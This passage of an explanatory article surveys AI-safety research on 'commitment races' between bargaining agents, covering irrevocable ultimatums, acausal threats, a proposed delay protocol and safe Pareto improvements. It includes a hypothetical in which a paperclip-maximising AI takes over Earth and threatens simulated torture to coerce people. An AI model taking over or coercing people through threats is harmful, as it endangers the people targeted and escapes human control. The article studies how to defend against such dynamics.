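Kokotajlo suggested that a young AI could work out sound principles for bargaining before it considers in detail what hostile agents might do, which is the dangerous part of its thinking. Its only commitment at first would be to follow that order. This could help an agent that knows about the danger in time, but it does nothing about one that has already made its demand.

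### A rock with an ultimatum

The most extreme early committer is a "rock with an ultimatum", an agent that can no longer reconsider anything. Persuasion and threats cannot change what it does, so giving in seems to be the only sensible response. But if everyone gives in, other agents have reason to make themselves unable to reconsider too.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online essay from April 2025 (ASI is artificial superintelligence), at first dismissed the problem. It argued that agents have no need to hurry, because each can think for as long as it likes if it finishes its own commitment before looking at the other's. An agent that wants to be a "rock", committed to a fixed demand whatever the others do, cannot count on them knowing this when they choose, so it has to make a demand compatible with theirs, such as half the pie.

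A commenter gave a different reason not to yield to an agent that has turned itself into a rock. Refusing punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, even though the rock itself cannot care. If agents generally refuse rocks, bullies no longer gain by turning into them. Hiding a rock's origin does not help for long, because once most rocks are former bullies in disguise, others will suspect every rock.

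The essay's author then found a possibly fatal flaw in the solution. An agent could refuse to yield to rocks in general but make an exception for those that became rocks before they could foresee that anyone would yield. The exception seems harmless because it could not have encouraged those agents to become rocks. But it makes becoming a rock without thinking ahead a winning strategy, so the race may return. Days earlier, the author had estimated a 75 per cent chance that the solution worked.

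A community that meets face to face can partly solve this problem by investigating how the rock came about and punishing whoever made it or profits from it, provided someone is left to punish. In the earlier example, the profits come from dealings that 20 other agents can withhold.

### Agents that reason about each other but never meet

Some decision theorists think agents could influence each other without any contact. If A and B can each predict in detail how the other would respond to them, each may adjust its behavior to the other, even if they are in parts of the universe that no signal can travel between. Researchers call this influence "acausal".

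The 2025 essay imagines people in 2050 who use a friendly superintelligence to simulate other ways history might have gone. In half the simulations, a hostile AI whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over the Earth. This AI realises that someone may be simulating it. It warns them that it will one day be able to simulate them, and that it will torture them if they are not making paperclips. The people check its code and find that it would carry out the threat. Switching off the simulation does not help, since similar AIs may exist elsewhere.

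None of the community's usual devices works here:

- Nobody can void the extra paperclips or take them away.
- The coercer has no trade, loans or membership to lose.
- An outsider would have to predict both parties to learn of the threat.
- The parties cannot discuss what counts as coercion or agree on a judge.

An outsider could punish the coercer only by refusing an acausal bargain with it or by creating, in the outsider's own region, things the coercer hates. Yudkowsky rejects threats of the second kind because he does not want reality to fill up with agents that pursue the opposite of others' goals.

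The remaining option is for the target to refuse, and the essay advises committing to refusal before running any such simulation. In Chicken, this is like wearing a blindfold, because removing a steering wheel is pointless if the other driver cannot see it. But a blindfolded driver also cannot see when swerving would prevent a crash, and two hostile agents that both commit blindly can end up carrying out their threats.

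Some theorists hope that rational agents would all reach the same fair decision because they reason alike. DiGiovanni doubts this, since real agents have to use approximations and are very unlikely to choose identical ones unless they are exact copies. Copies would share the same goals, so they would have less to bargain about.

A coercer that can predict each target separately knows which ones will concede, so agents that refuse cannot protect those that give in. The whole problem may not be real, though. Nobody has shown that one agent could predict a distant one in enough detail, and an agent may be able to avoid trying to make such predictions.

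### A compulsory delay

Agents that do share a world can do more about timing. A proposed protocol called Boomerang would give them a chance to withdraw commitments made in haste. They would register commitments on a common system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each one arrived. The main rules are:

1. A commitment does not bind until a fixed period has passed, say one minute.
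2. Before the period ends, its maker chooses whether to keep or withdraw it, and sends the system the choice in scrambled form. Nobody can read this, but everyone can check it when the maker reveals the choice afterwards.
3. The choice may depend on what happens to an earlier commitment, but not a later one.

Suppose Alice and Bob play Chicken. If they crash, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. Alice commits to going straight, and a second later Bob does too, before he has seen her commitment. Ordinarily they would crash, but under the protocol Bob can choose to withdraw his commitment if Alice keeps hers. Alice cannot make her choice depend on his, so she keeps her commitment, and Bob swerves.

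Alice must not be able to convince Bob early that she will keep her commitment, or there would be a new race to convince the other side first. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns her final choice too soon cancel the commitment. A further rule leaves room for bargaining. Bob could propose that they both stop, and offer to publicly call Alice braver and pay her 1. She would then get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20.

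The rules do not force Bob to back down. He could go straight anyway, hoping to frighten Alice now or earn a reputation for ruthlessness. Anonymous players could build neither a ruthless reputation nor a good one. Alice might also evade the secrecy rule by announcing her choice and paying a reliable go-between to register it for her.

The protocol is vulnerable to drivers who stay outside it. A driver equally likely to commit first or second averages −5 under the protocol, while one who makes an immediately binding commitment outside it gets 10 if the other sees this and swerves. Leaving therefore gains a driver 15, so the others need a penalty of more than 15 to keep everyone in. Alternatively, they can refuse to swerve for such a driver about 14 per cent of the time, which removes the advantage but raises their own average loss in those encounters from 20 to about 31.

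The proposal relies on making the common system easier to use and more convincing than the alternatives, recruiting the most important players first, and later penalising commitments made outside it. However, each participant would again prefer that someone else impose the penalties. The proposal also calls for starting early, since players who don't yet know whether they will be strong have more reason to agree than those who already are.

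### Limiting the damage when commitments clash

Other repairs are for the cases, sometimes unavoidable, where incompatible commitments meet. The 2025 essay proposes one for two agents dividing a pie without seeing each other's demands. If both demand D per cent and D is over 50, they start with half each. Each then destroys any part of the other's share above 100 − D, plus another half a point for every point its own final share falls short of D. Each ends up with 200 − 3D per cent.

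| Each side demands | Each side ends with | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |

Without the extra half point, an agent could demand 70 per cent at no risk. It would get 70 if the other asked for only 30, and would otherwise be cut back to the 49 it could have got with a modest demand. The essay predicts that superintelligent agents will guess each other's demands well enough to keep the overlap small. If they do not, the rule destroys much of what they are dividing, and two demands of 67 per cent destroy all of it.

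Safe Pareto improvements change the consequences of a conflict rather than who gets what. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). Two parties agree beforehand on a change that leaves both at least as well off as without it, however their agents' bargaining turns out. For example, they might replace any war with a simulation and accept its result. The agents must still bargain as if the war would be real, since a milder outcome could otherwise tempt them to make harsher demands. In a 2024 post, DiGiovanni considered when each party has its own reason to adopt such an agreement, and the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on the subject in April 2026. Two parties can make one even if others refuse to take part, but it has to be in place before they commit. DiGiovanni would leave most questions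 of bargaining strategy to more capable AIs and focus on having such safeguards ready in time.
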